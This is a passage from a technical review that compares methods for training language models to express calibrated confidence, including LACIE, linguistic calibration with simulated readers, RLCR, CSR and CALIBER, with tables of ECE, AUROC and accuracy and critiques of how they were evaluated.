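| Method | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated uncertainty | 32.5% | 66.0% | 44.0% |
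| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.0% | 74.0% | 54.0% |
| LoVeC with DPO | 46.0% | 66.0% | 48.0% |
| GUPO with plain entropy | 18.0% | 72.0% | 52.0% |
| GUPO with SAGE | 57.0% | 74.0% | 65.0% |

The TriviaQA results give the clearest support for SAGE. SAGE's accuracy on its most confident 80% of answers was close to that of supervised fine-tuning (50.6% against 49.4%), so its 11-point lead on the most confident half comes mainly from better ranking. On MATH-500, with only 100 test questions, SAGE tied with supervised fine-tuning. The large gap between the two targets on MMLU-Pro probably comes partly from a difference in the answers themselves, because the two models could have the same overall accuracy only if nearly all of the plain-entropy model's least confident fifth of answers were right.

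The formula also doesn't match the experiments. Raising $c$ makes conflicting answers more similar, which cannot raise the entropy. Yet the average target on MATH-500 rose from 0.19 at $c = 0$ to 0.47 at $c = 1$. The code may compute something different from the printed formula, so anyone reimplementing SAGE should first check the targets on a few simple groups.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent and wrong, so SAGE shares the main weakness of other targets based on agreement.

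### The comparison on TriviaQA

Bani-Harouni and colleagues included PPO-M and PPO-C as baselines for *Rewarding Doubt*, their method with a log-score reward.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3459 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.3262 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.3607 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.0226 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

The accuracies of PPO-M and PPO-C suggest that the rows don't all start from the same model, which may be why the two methods appear to have had almost no effect. The paper doesn't explain how it obtained these baselines. They may be the models released by Leng and colleagues, who started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. If so, they weren't trained from the untrained model in the first row.

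The two baselines, PPO-M and PPO-C, may also have stated lower confidence than the untrained model, but their additional wrong answers would have canceled most of the benefit to ECE. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was at most 0.90 for PPO-M and 0.89 for PPO-C. The untrained model's average was probably close to its own limit of 0.98, since it mostly stated 8 or more.

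*Rewarding Doubt* also had the advantage of training on TriviaQA questions with graded answers, while PPO-M and PPO-C used general prompts and no answer key. On CommonsenseQA, which it had not trained on, *Rewarding Doubt* had an ECE of 0.293, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.282. Leng and colleagues report 0.121 for PPO-M and 0.046 for PPO-C with Llama on the same dataset. These results show how much the choice of test matters, but they don't establish that the preference methods transfer better, because the models and prompts differ.

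None of this explains the AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54, which are close to guessing and in line with the averages in the original paper. The original ECEs were also lowest on SciQ, where the models were right about 90% of the time and high confidence was mostly justified. For a developer who has graded answers, the comparison shows that training on them gives much better factual calibration. It is not a fair test of whether PPO-M and PPO-C improve on ordinary PPO, because all three would need the same starting model, prompts and data.

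### When to use preferences

Preference methods make the most sense for tasks without an answer key, such as advice, summaries or open-ended writing, and for developers who already train with PPO or DPO and want to avoid making overconfidence worse. For these developers, the first step is to run the four-part test on the reward model, which requires only existing preference pairs with confidence scores appended. If the reward model scores the same response higher when the stated confidence is high, CDPO or PPO-M can use the same pairs to correct this bias. PPO-C avoids retraining the reward model but relies on a threshold unrelated to correctness.

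SAGE suits questions that have short, comparable answers but no answer key, as long as the model doesn't often repeat the same mistake. A small set of graded answers still helps with any of these methods, to measure the AUROC and rescale the confidence. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the graded answers are more useful for training a predictor or for a reward based on correctness.

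## Training against a simulated listener or reader

Most chatbot users never see a confidence score. They judge an answer by explicit phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure" and by implicit cues such as tone and supporting detail. Two methods from 2024 therefore train the model on what a reader comes to believe from its text, whether or not the text contains a number. Both need questions with known answers and a second language model that simulates the reader.

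Under this aim, a text is calibrated for a reader if the answers the reader considers 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. The same text can be calibrated for one reader and misleading for another.

### LACIE: a listener that accepts or rejects

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, set up a game between a speaker model and a listener model.

1. The speaker, Mistral-7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The prompt asks for one or two sentences that reflect how confident the model is.
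2. A follow-up prompt extracts the short answer, and a program compares it with the answer key.
3. The program replaces the answer in the response with a placeholder.
4. The listener, also Mistral-7B, reads the response and gives a probability of accepting it. Its prompt tells it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only the phrasing.
5. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
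6. The program ranks pairs of responses to the same question, and DPO trains the speaker on the pairs.

The placeholder hides the answer from the listener, which would otherwise tend to use its own knowledge. Without the placeholder, a listener that used the same model as the speaker accepted most responses.

The table shows the preference ordering. The last column gives the points that people received for the same outcomes in a later experiment.

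| Speaker's answer | Listener | Rank | Points for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Best (tied) | +1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Best (tied) | +1 |
| Right | Rejects | Middle | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst | −1 |

With these points, accepting an answer is the better choice on average if it has more than a 57% chance of being right. Because the listener can only accept or reject, all that matters is whether the chance is above or below 57%. The ordering therefore doesn't reward the speaker for sounding surer at 99% than at 70%, and any finer calibration is a by-product. The threshold in step 5 also doesn't depend on correctness. About half of the training responses count as accepted, however accurate the speaker is.

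The ordering produces five kinds of pair, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept 2,757 of each. In three kinds, the listener accepted one response and rejected the other. The rejected response is preferred in two of these and the accepted response in one, so the data push the speaker toward doubt by two to one. In another kind, a wrong answer is preferred to a right one because the listener rejected both. The right answer is preferred to the wrong one in two of the five kinds, which probably explains why accuracy didn't suffer.

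### LACIE's results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained base and chat versions of three models with LoRA for at most 250 steps, then tested them on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions with the same listener. Each cell lists results for the original model, a model trained on pairs ranked only by correctness, and a model trained with LACIE, in that order.

| Speaker | AUROC | ECE | Abstentions |
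|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.54 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.12 | 1% / 9% / 25% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.21 / 0.09 | 14% / 6% / 29% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.57 / 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.24 / 0.12 | 13% / 10% / 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 0.59 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 3% / 9% / 8% |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.21 / 0.14 | 13% / 12% / 33% |
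| Llama-3-70B, chat | 0.61 / 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 2% / 5% / 5% |

LACIE raised the AUROC of every model. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, training on correctness alone, without the listener, did about as well.

The ECE in this table compares the listener's probability with correctness, gives every bin equal weight and leaves out abstentions. It can't be compared with the ECE of a stated number, although the table in *Rewarding Doubt* lists both.

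The base models learned to say "I don't know" although no response in the training data did so. Mistral's accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was 60%, compared with 59% before training. The original model had correctly answered only 33% of the questions that the trained model declined, compared with 62% of the rest. The base version of Llama-3-70B was less selective, and before training it had correctly answered 47% of the questions it later declined. Abstentions may also account for part of the rise in AUROC, if the calculation included them, because a response without an answer counts as wrong and is easy for a listener to reject.

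On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, Mistral's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone. The share of informative answers fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Non-answers count as truthful on this test, but the increase in them accounts for at most about 9 of the 28 points gained.

After training, the model also added more details to its answers and, when it was confident, sometimes stressed how obvious the question was. For example, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for answering that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December.

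### LACIE with human listeners

Five crowdworkers then replaced the simulated listener. They judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 trivia questions from before and after training, presented as a teammate's answers in a game. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues dropped cases where a worker already knew the answer, which left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

| | Original model | LACIE |
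|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Total points | 6 | 33.5 |

People accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers and 41% of the trained model's, while accepting right answers at almost the same rate. This is good evidence that the training carried over from a 7-billion-parameter listener to people, though the sample is small. Some of the rejections were probably easy, because the trained model gave no answer to several questions it would have got wrong. The workers' instructions also set a larger penalty for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one, as the training did.

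### Calibration defined by a reader's forecasts

A paragraph can contain many claims, and a listener who accepts or rejects it as a whole can't say which of them to believe. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, test the paragraph through questions that a reader might later have to answer. A reader $f$ reads a text $z$ and then gives a probability $f(x,z)_y$ to each possible answer $y$ to a related question $x$. In the version of the definition that their experiments measure, the model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

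$$P\bigl(Y = \arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

This is the usual calibration condition applied to the reader's forecasts instead of the model's confidence. The term "linguistic calibration" is older and first had a narrower meaning. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, which used control tokens to set a chatbot's phrasing, it meant that the doubt expressed in a response matches how likely the response is to be wrong, regardless of what a reader believes. Band and colleagues treat this earlier meaning as the special case of a text with a single claim.

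The first stage of training, summary distillation, teaches the model to put confidence statements into a paragraph.

1. Claude 2 turns each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Llama 2 7B writes eight paragraphs for each request.
3. Claude 2 merges the eight into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains Llama 2 7B to write the merged paragraph directly.

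Like other targets based on agreement, these statements are overconfident when the model repeats the same mistake. The second stage can correct this because it uses the known answers. The model writes a paragraph, a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question, and PPO trains the model with the forecast's log score as the reward.

Claude would be too expensive as the reader for every sample, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists the answers that the paragraph proposes, and the other gives each of them a probability. Because the second model judges each answer separately, the probabilities may not add up to 1. A penalty in the reward corrects this:

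$$R = \log f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|1 - \sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|, \qquad \lambda = 5,$$

where $y$ is now the correct answer. Without the penalty, the model could raise its reward with text that makes the reader give every candidate a high probability. If the probabilities add up to $Z > 1$, the most the model can gain is $\log Z$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda(Z-1)$ for any $\lambda > 1$. Band and colleagues prove that the reward is then strictly proper.

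The reward also avoids SaySelf's incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. The score depends on the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer, so a paragraph that only dismisses a false answer gets the lowest log score.

### A hedged date and its score

Suppose a model writing a paragraph about a bridge assigns a 70% probability to the bridge having opened in 1932 and 30% to 1933. The reader then has to name the year. The table compares three ways to write the sentence about the opening, leaving out the penalty on the sum. Training raises any probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001, so the lowest possible log score is −9.21.

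| Sentence in the paragraph | Reader's forecast | Score if 1932 | Score if 1933 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932." | 1932: 1.00 | 0 | −9.21 | −2.76 |
| "It might have opened in 1932." | 1932: 0.55 | −0.60 | −9.21 | −3.18 |
| "I estimate a 70% chance that it opened in 1932 and a 30% chance that it was 1933." | 1932: 0.70, 1933: 0.30 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |

The 0.55 is the average of five human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected for a similar sentence, "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." The ratings ranged from 45 to 65 out of 100.

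The vague hedge scores worse than the flat claim because it lowers the reader's belief in 1932 without raising it for any other year. The penalty on the sum would lower its score by another 2.25. The reward therefore favors naming the alternatives over just sounding unsure, and the trained model does name them. In one biomedical sample, it gave 70% and 20% to two wrong answers and 10% to the right one, which scores −2.30.

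### Results and transfer tests

The table gives accuracy and the ECE of the reader's top answer. The model in the first column was trained using PPO with a reward for correctness alone. Claude is the reader in every row except the second.

| Test | Correctness reward | Summary distillation only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.404 | 57.4% / 0.163 | 60.1% / 0.116 |
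| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

The first column is a weak baseline for calibration because that model expresses no doubt. When Claude was the reader, Band and colleagues set the model's confidence to 1, so its ECE equals its error rate. Comparing the other two columns is more informative, and shows that reinforcement learning lowered the ECE in all six tests and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.8 points. On the four question sets, the final model's single paragraph also had a lower ECE than Claude's summaries of eight paragraphs (for example, 0.108 against 0.112 on TriviaQA and 0.213 against 0.295 on SciQ). The model had first learned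 to imitate summaries of that kind.

The training transferred only partly to distant subjects. On BioASQ, where ECE was 0.342 and accuracy 39%, the model's confidences would still badly mislead a reader. The biographies test a different skill, because every claim needs its own confidence, much as in LoVeC, which puts a number after each sentence. Band and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. They report no AUROC or Brier score for any test, but their plots show that the confidences cover a wide range and don't cluster around the average accuracy.

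### Readers who differ from the simulated one

Both methods calibrate the text for only one reader, which is their weak point. LACIE's automatic tests use the same listener as its training. In Band and colleagues' work, Claude supplied the forecasts for training and judged most of the tests. The two human studies are therefore the most important evidence that the training works for other readers.

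Band and colleagues' human readers were unusually similar to the simulated one. Only 15 of 117 candidates passed the qualifying rounds. Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they knew and take the text literally, and the worked examples all used numbers. They later removed the labels of five readers who agreed poorly with Claude. These five had scored perfectly on an hour-long qualifying test, so they may have become careless, but the same rule would remove a careful reader who understands hedges differently. Even so, the remaining readers' confidences had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's for the final model.

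The readers in this study took the text literally and gave unhedged paragraphs a confidence of almost exactly 1, whereas Tao and colleagues' annotators rated one unhedged sentence at 70 to 85 out of 100, with an average of 78. If readers gave every unhedged statement a confidence of 0.78, the correctness-reward model would have an ECE of about 0.15 on TriviaQA instead of 0.367. One sentence is weak evidence, but it suggests that the gap between the first and last columns depends heavily on the reader.

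Words leave more room for disagreement than numbers. For the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a list in which "possible" means 30%. In the experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took it to mean 42% on average. People also read "possible" as a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, which is less severe but was equally common. A phrase calibrated on trivia could therefore sound too certain in medical advice. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's confidence statements are percentages. This makes their results more likely to hold for other readers than those of a method that relies on wording, such as LACIE, which depends more on tone and detail.

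Language models are imperfect stand-ins for human readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave probability phrases roughly the same values as people do, but gave the same phrase a higher value when they believed the statement it was attached to. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) argues that models quantify such phrases differently from people. LACIE replaces the answer with a placeholder, which reduces the influence of the listener's beliefs. Band and colleagues' smaller reader is given the answers. The part of it that assigns probabilities starts from the same weights as the model in training, so it may assign higher probabilities to that model's misconceptions than an outsider would.

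Detail is a risky cue for the same reason. Another study cited by *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, and that longer explanations make them more confident whether or not the answer is right. The details a LACIE-trained model adds help a listener only if the model reserves them for correct answers. On unfamiliar questions, where the model is more likely to make errors it doesn't detect, the same style would make its mistakes more convincing. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on such models in more than one language.

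Some evidence also suggests that expressed doubt helps. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a large 2024 experiment in which first-person hedges made people rely less on wrong answers. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews further studies in which such wording changed people's trust, agreement with the model and performance on tasks. But it also matters whether readers check the answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw uncertainty marked on single tokens agreed with the model more often, apparently without getting better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations between pieces of information made people click fewer links and run fewer searches. The experiment tested added displays, not trained wording, but it suggests that readers may treat a model's own doubts as a substitute for checking.

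Human data can replace the simulated reader for choosing phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) maps a model's confidence to hedges using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". A smaller vocabulary may be safer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* identifies five expressions that people interpret consistently enough for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The wide range reported for "possible" suggests that even this scale needs a number beside each phrase for important decisions.

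## Testing whether the calibration is real and carries over

Testing starts with held-out questions of the kind used in training, because a model that fails on these needs no further tests.

### What a low ECE can hide

A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. This case is easy to spot in a histogram of the stated confidences. In the histogram Damani and colleagues plotted for their HotpotQA model trained with RLCR, the confidences cover the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. Their RLVR model stated 0.9 or more almost every time.

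ECE can also change while the model's stated confidence stays the same. In the long reinforcement-learning run by Xi and colleagues, ECE was 0.121 during a stretch of training when accuracy was 80.9%, and 0.222 during another when accuracy was 68.8%. An overconfident model therefore looks better calibrated on easier questions.

In one extreme example, Damani and colleagues' RLVR model had a lower ECE on CommonsenseQA than their RLCR model (0.09 versus 0.30) but a worse AUROC (0.50 versus 0.73). The RLVR model was nearly always certain, and its ECE was low because it happened to be right 90.8% of the time on this dataset. The RLCR model was much better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but its stated confidences were too low. It was right 91.3% of the time, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.09 of its ECE.

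Having few test questions inflates ECE, because ECE can't be negative and random errors in the bins add up instead of canceling. A perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions and about 0.02 on 2,000. Small samples also make ECE more sensitive to the choice of bins, as in the earlier ten-answer example. With 734 to 1,155 questions per test, Kim and Kang found that replacing ten-bin ECE with other estimators changed the gap between stated confidence and answer probability by only 0.004 to 0.027. For AUROC, the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, matters most. The RLCR model's AUROC on CommonsenseQA has a margin of error of 0.06 despite 1,220 questions, because only about 106 answers were wrong.

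Grading errors can distort measured calibration more than the choice of bins does. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the answers to which a calibrated model gives 0.9 confidence will have a measured accuracy of 0.81. The word-overlap rule that Bani-Harouni and colleagues use for TriviaQA accepts "King George V" when the correct answer is "King George VI", but rejects a correct answer that adds four words to a one-word reference. Kim and Kang found that, for the same answers, exact match gave an accuracy 0.106 lower on average than a more lenient rule. A person should therefore regrade a sample of the answers, including both high-confidence and low-confidence ones.

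### Accuracy, overall and on hard questions

Calibration scores can improve because the answers get worse. When Damani and colleagues trained a model's whole output on a Brier reward alone, its ECE, Brier score and accuracy all fell to 0.00.

A well-designed reward need not affect general ability. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B before and after RLCR training on mathematics. Six of seven scores on general benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a test of instruction following, changed by less than a point. The seventh, on a small set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 2.5 points.

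Average accuracy can hide losses on hard questions. Outside mathematics, Damani and colleagues' mathematics-trained RLCR model averaged 50.9% accuracy, close to the RLVR model's 52.5%. But it got only 12.0% right on SimpleQA, compared with 15.2% for RLVR, and 43.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50.0%. The SimpleQA difference is larger than the margins of error, while the GPQA difference is less certain. RLCR did slightly better than RLVR on the easier CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA.

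The supervised warm-up before RLCR had a larger drawback. It lowered average ECE outside mathematics from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. They added a short instruction to the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers there, and accuracy rose to 49.8%.

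With that instruction, ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, so some of the apparent calibration gain probably came from the misplaced numbers, which are easy for a model to classify as wrong. Reading a few dozen wrong answers is a quick way to find such problems.

### Testing on new tasks

Most users will ask questions that differ from the training set. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and tested it on MedQA (medical exam questions) and CommonsenseQA. The last row below shows a hypothetical model that always states 0.63 confidence, which is the trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

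| Method | MedQA, ECE | MedQA, AUROC | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 0.4480 | 0.508 | 0.2820 | 0.543 |
| Trained probe | 0.2099 | 0.551 | 0.4819 | 0.537 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.1145 | 0.665 | 0.2930 | 0.639 |
| Always 0.63 | 0.115 | 0.500 | 0.085 | 0.500 |

The method reduced ECE by three quarters on MedQA but did not reduce it on CommonsenseQA. The constant matches the method's ECE on MedQA and beats it on CommonsenseQA, so ECE gives no evidence here that the model judges individual answers. The AUROCs rose on both datasets, which is evidence that it does. The probe's lower ECE on TriviaQA did not carry over to either dataset.

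The comparison on CommonsenseQA is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the untrained model's ECE runs from 0.221 to 0.342. Its accuracy interval is about as wide as 240 answers would produce, compared with about 1,300 for the trained model. The two ECE figures may therefore cover different questions, perhaps because many of the untrained model's outputs were unusable.

Damani and colleagues tested their RLCR model, trained on HotpotQA, on six other datasets. Its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 for RLVR, 0.38 for RLVR with a probe and 0.24 for RLVR with a separate classifier. The constant in the last column below is 0.44, the RLCR model's accuracy on held-out questions similar to its training questions.

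| Dataset | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, always 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
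| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The constant has an average ECE of 0.24, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR is mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, where few answers are right, and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where nearly all are. It seems to adjust its confidence to the difficulty of a new dataset, but not enough. RLCR has a larger advantage in Brier score, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.26 for the constant. Its AUROC is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for RLVR.

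RLCR also improves calibration over RLVR with other models and other training data. For OLMo-2-7B, average ECE on new datasets was 0.20 after RLCR and 0.48 after RLVR. The corresponding averages were 0.17 and 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.25 and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than a separate classifier: the model reasons about its uncertainty, its confidence has to adjust as its accuracy changes during training, and it uses the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence. They tested only the first. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, average ECE on new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below RLVR's 0.46, so the analysis explains a small part of the difference between RLCR and RLVR.

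These results mean that a model's ranking of answers by confidence is more likely to carry over to a new task than its level of confidence. A developer can correct the level by fitting a curve to graded answers from the new task. On GPQA, however, the AUROC is only 0.55, so rescaling would not make the confidence useful.

### Confidences that add up to more than 1

If only one of several answers can be right, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence follows this rule. They sampled many responses to a question, grouped those with the same answer, averaged the stated confidence in each group and added up the averages. If a model gives "Sydney" an average confidence of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.6, the sum is 1.4, so at least one of the two averages is too high.

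The test needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on real users' questions. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On new datasets, the RLCR and RLVR models both had sums above 1, but RLCR's were much closer to it.

A sum above 1 does not prove that the model is miscalibrated on the answers it usually gives. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time. The usual answer is right on 80% of the questions and the other answer on the other 20%. If the model can't tell which answer it has just given, its calibrated confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for both. The sum is 1.48, although 74% of its sampled answers are right. The excess comes from the rare answer, which has a confidence of 0.74 but is right only 20% of the time. This overconfidence matters to a program that compares several candidate answers, and much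 less to a user who sees one.

Passing the test also proves little. A model that repeats one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 has a sum of 0.9.

In a related check, Kim and Kang gave five untrained models an answer and asked only for their confidence in it. Confidence in a correct TriviaQA answer was 0.152 higher for its standard spelling than for another accepted spelling. The models were on average only 0.056 more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong answer taken from another model, and in 22% of pairs they were less confident in the correct one. The same check on a trained model would show whether its confidence depends on the content of an answer or on its wording.

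### Calibration and faithfulness

Yona and colleagues (2024) discussed another property, faithfulness, which is whether the confidence a model expresses matches how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. A model that answers "Sydney" in eight of ten samples is faithful if it states a confidence of 0.8. That confidence is also calibrated if such answers are right 80% of the time. A model that consistently repeats a misconception can be faithful but badly calibrated. Always stating its average accuracy would make a model calibrated but not faithful, because its stated confidence would not vary with the consistency of its answers.

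Methods that train on agreement among samples aim to make stated confidence faithful to that agreement, while a reward based on correctness does not tie confidence to the samples. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, after RLCR training, stated widely varying confidences across responses with the same answer, and that these confidences did not track how many of the samples agreed.

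The second finding is not in itself a calibration failure, since RLCR never rewards agreement. But identical answers to a question are either all right or all wrong, so any variance in their confidences adds to the average Brier score. Averaging the confidences removes that part of the error.

Yu and colleagues propose to change the samples instead, so that agreement becomes a good sign of correctness. Their method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), samples eight responses and gives each the reward

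$$r = y + \lambda\,\bigl[\,y\,a + (1-y)(1-a)\,\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the correctness label, $a$ the share of the other responses that agree, and $\lambda$ a weight that grows during training. Right answers earn more for agreeing with the others, and wrong answers earn more for disagreeing. The model states no confidence. A program calculates it from the semantic entropy of several samples as $\exp(-\text{SE})$, which is 1 if they all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers.

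The weight $\lambda$ ends above 1. At that point, an answer that no other sample shares earns more if it is wrong ($\lambda$) than if it is right (1). This could make right answers harder to learn on hard questions, where they are rare.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Damani and colleagues report an ECE of 0.03 for RLCR on HotpotQA, while Yu and colleagues report 0.18 to 0.24. Damani and colleagues' model read paragraphs that contained the evidence and got 62% of the answers right. Yu and colleagues' three models got 21% to 30% right, which suggests that they answered from memory, so the two papers measure different tasks.

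Even for identical answers, the average AUROC of answer probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757 when Kim and Kang scored them in a second context. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702, so answer probability ranked answers worse on average in the first context and better in the second. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same starting model, training data, test questions, prompts and grader for every method.

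Yu and colleagues ran many of these tests on *Rewarding Doubt* and RLCR. They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. Each table cell shows the average ECE, then the average AUROC.

| Model | Original | RLVR | *Rewarding Doubt* | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.108 / 0.834 |
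| Qwen | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.111 / 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 / 0.743 | 0.206 / 0.748 | 0.133 / 0.802 | 0.184 / 0.675 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

*Rewarding Doubt* ranked answers better than RLCR with all three models and had a lower ECE with two of them. However, its average accuracy with Mistral was 29%, against 43% for the original model and 41% for RLCR. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had found that accuracy stayed stable, and their method never trains the answers directly. Asking for a confidence may have changed the answers here, or the rerun may differ from the original method.

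The comparison with CSR is less even because models trained with *Rewarding Doubt* and RLCR state their confidence as a number, while the other three columns report confidence measured by agreement among several samples. Even the original models, measured by agreement, had a higher AUROC than RLCR. Applying the sampling measure to all five would separate the effect of training from the effect of how confidence is measured.

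Other reruns put the earlier methods in a different order. In Damani and colleagues' own test, training only the analysis and the confidence, much as *Rewarding Doubt* does, produced confidence scores that ranked answers less well than RLCR's. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model on text and images, and reports that SaySelf was the best calibrated of the earlier reinforcement-learning methods. The accuracy of the paper's own method, C3RL, was 7.9% higher than SaySelf's on text and 19.2% higher on images. One would expect SaySelf to be weaker on accuracy because its reward gives no extra credit for a right answer.

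*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reran RLCR, DCPO and CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before its answer. All three improved ECE and the Brier score during training, but AUROC got worse. A developer who watches only ECE would therefore keep training while the confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

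The most tightly controlled comparison is by Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*. They gave every method the same starting checkpoint, the same version of GRPO (without division by the standard deviation) and 500 training steps. What varied was when the model states its confidence and what target it gets. Their own method asks for one confidence before the reasoning, $c_{\text{pre}}$, and one after the answer, $c_{\text{post}}$. Apart from a format term, the reward is

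$$R = y + \bigl[1-(c_{\text{pre}}-a)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(c_{\text{post}}-y)^2\bigr],$$

where $a$ is now the share of right answers among all the responses to the question. The two confidences thus have the same targets as P(IK) and P(True).

On held-out mathematics problems, the method lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that states a single confidence. Accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The method also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, though it was not trained on either. The baselines reproduce the main design choices of earlier methods, such as RLCR's target, but not every detail of the published versions, so the results are better evidence about those choices than about the original methods.

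All these comparisons come from teams that have their own method, and in each paper that method leads on at least some of the main metrics. No neutral team appears to have compared the methods yet. The papers also disagree about earlier methods, which is a reason to rerun two or three candidates on one's own data before choosing.

### Larger and deployed models

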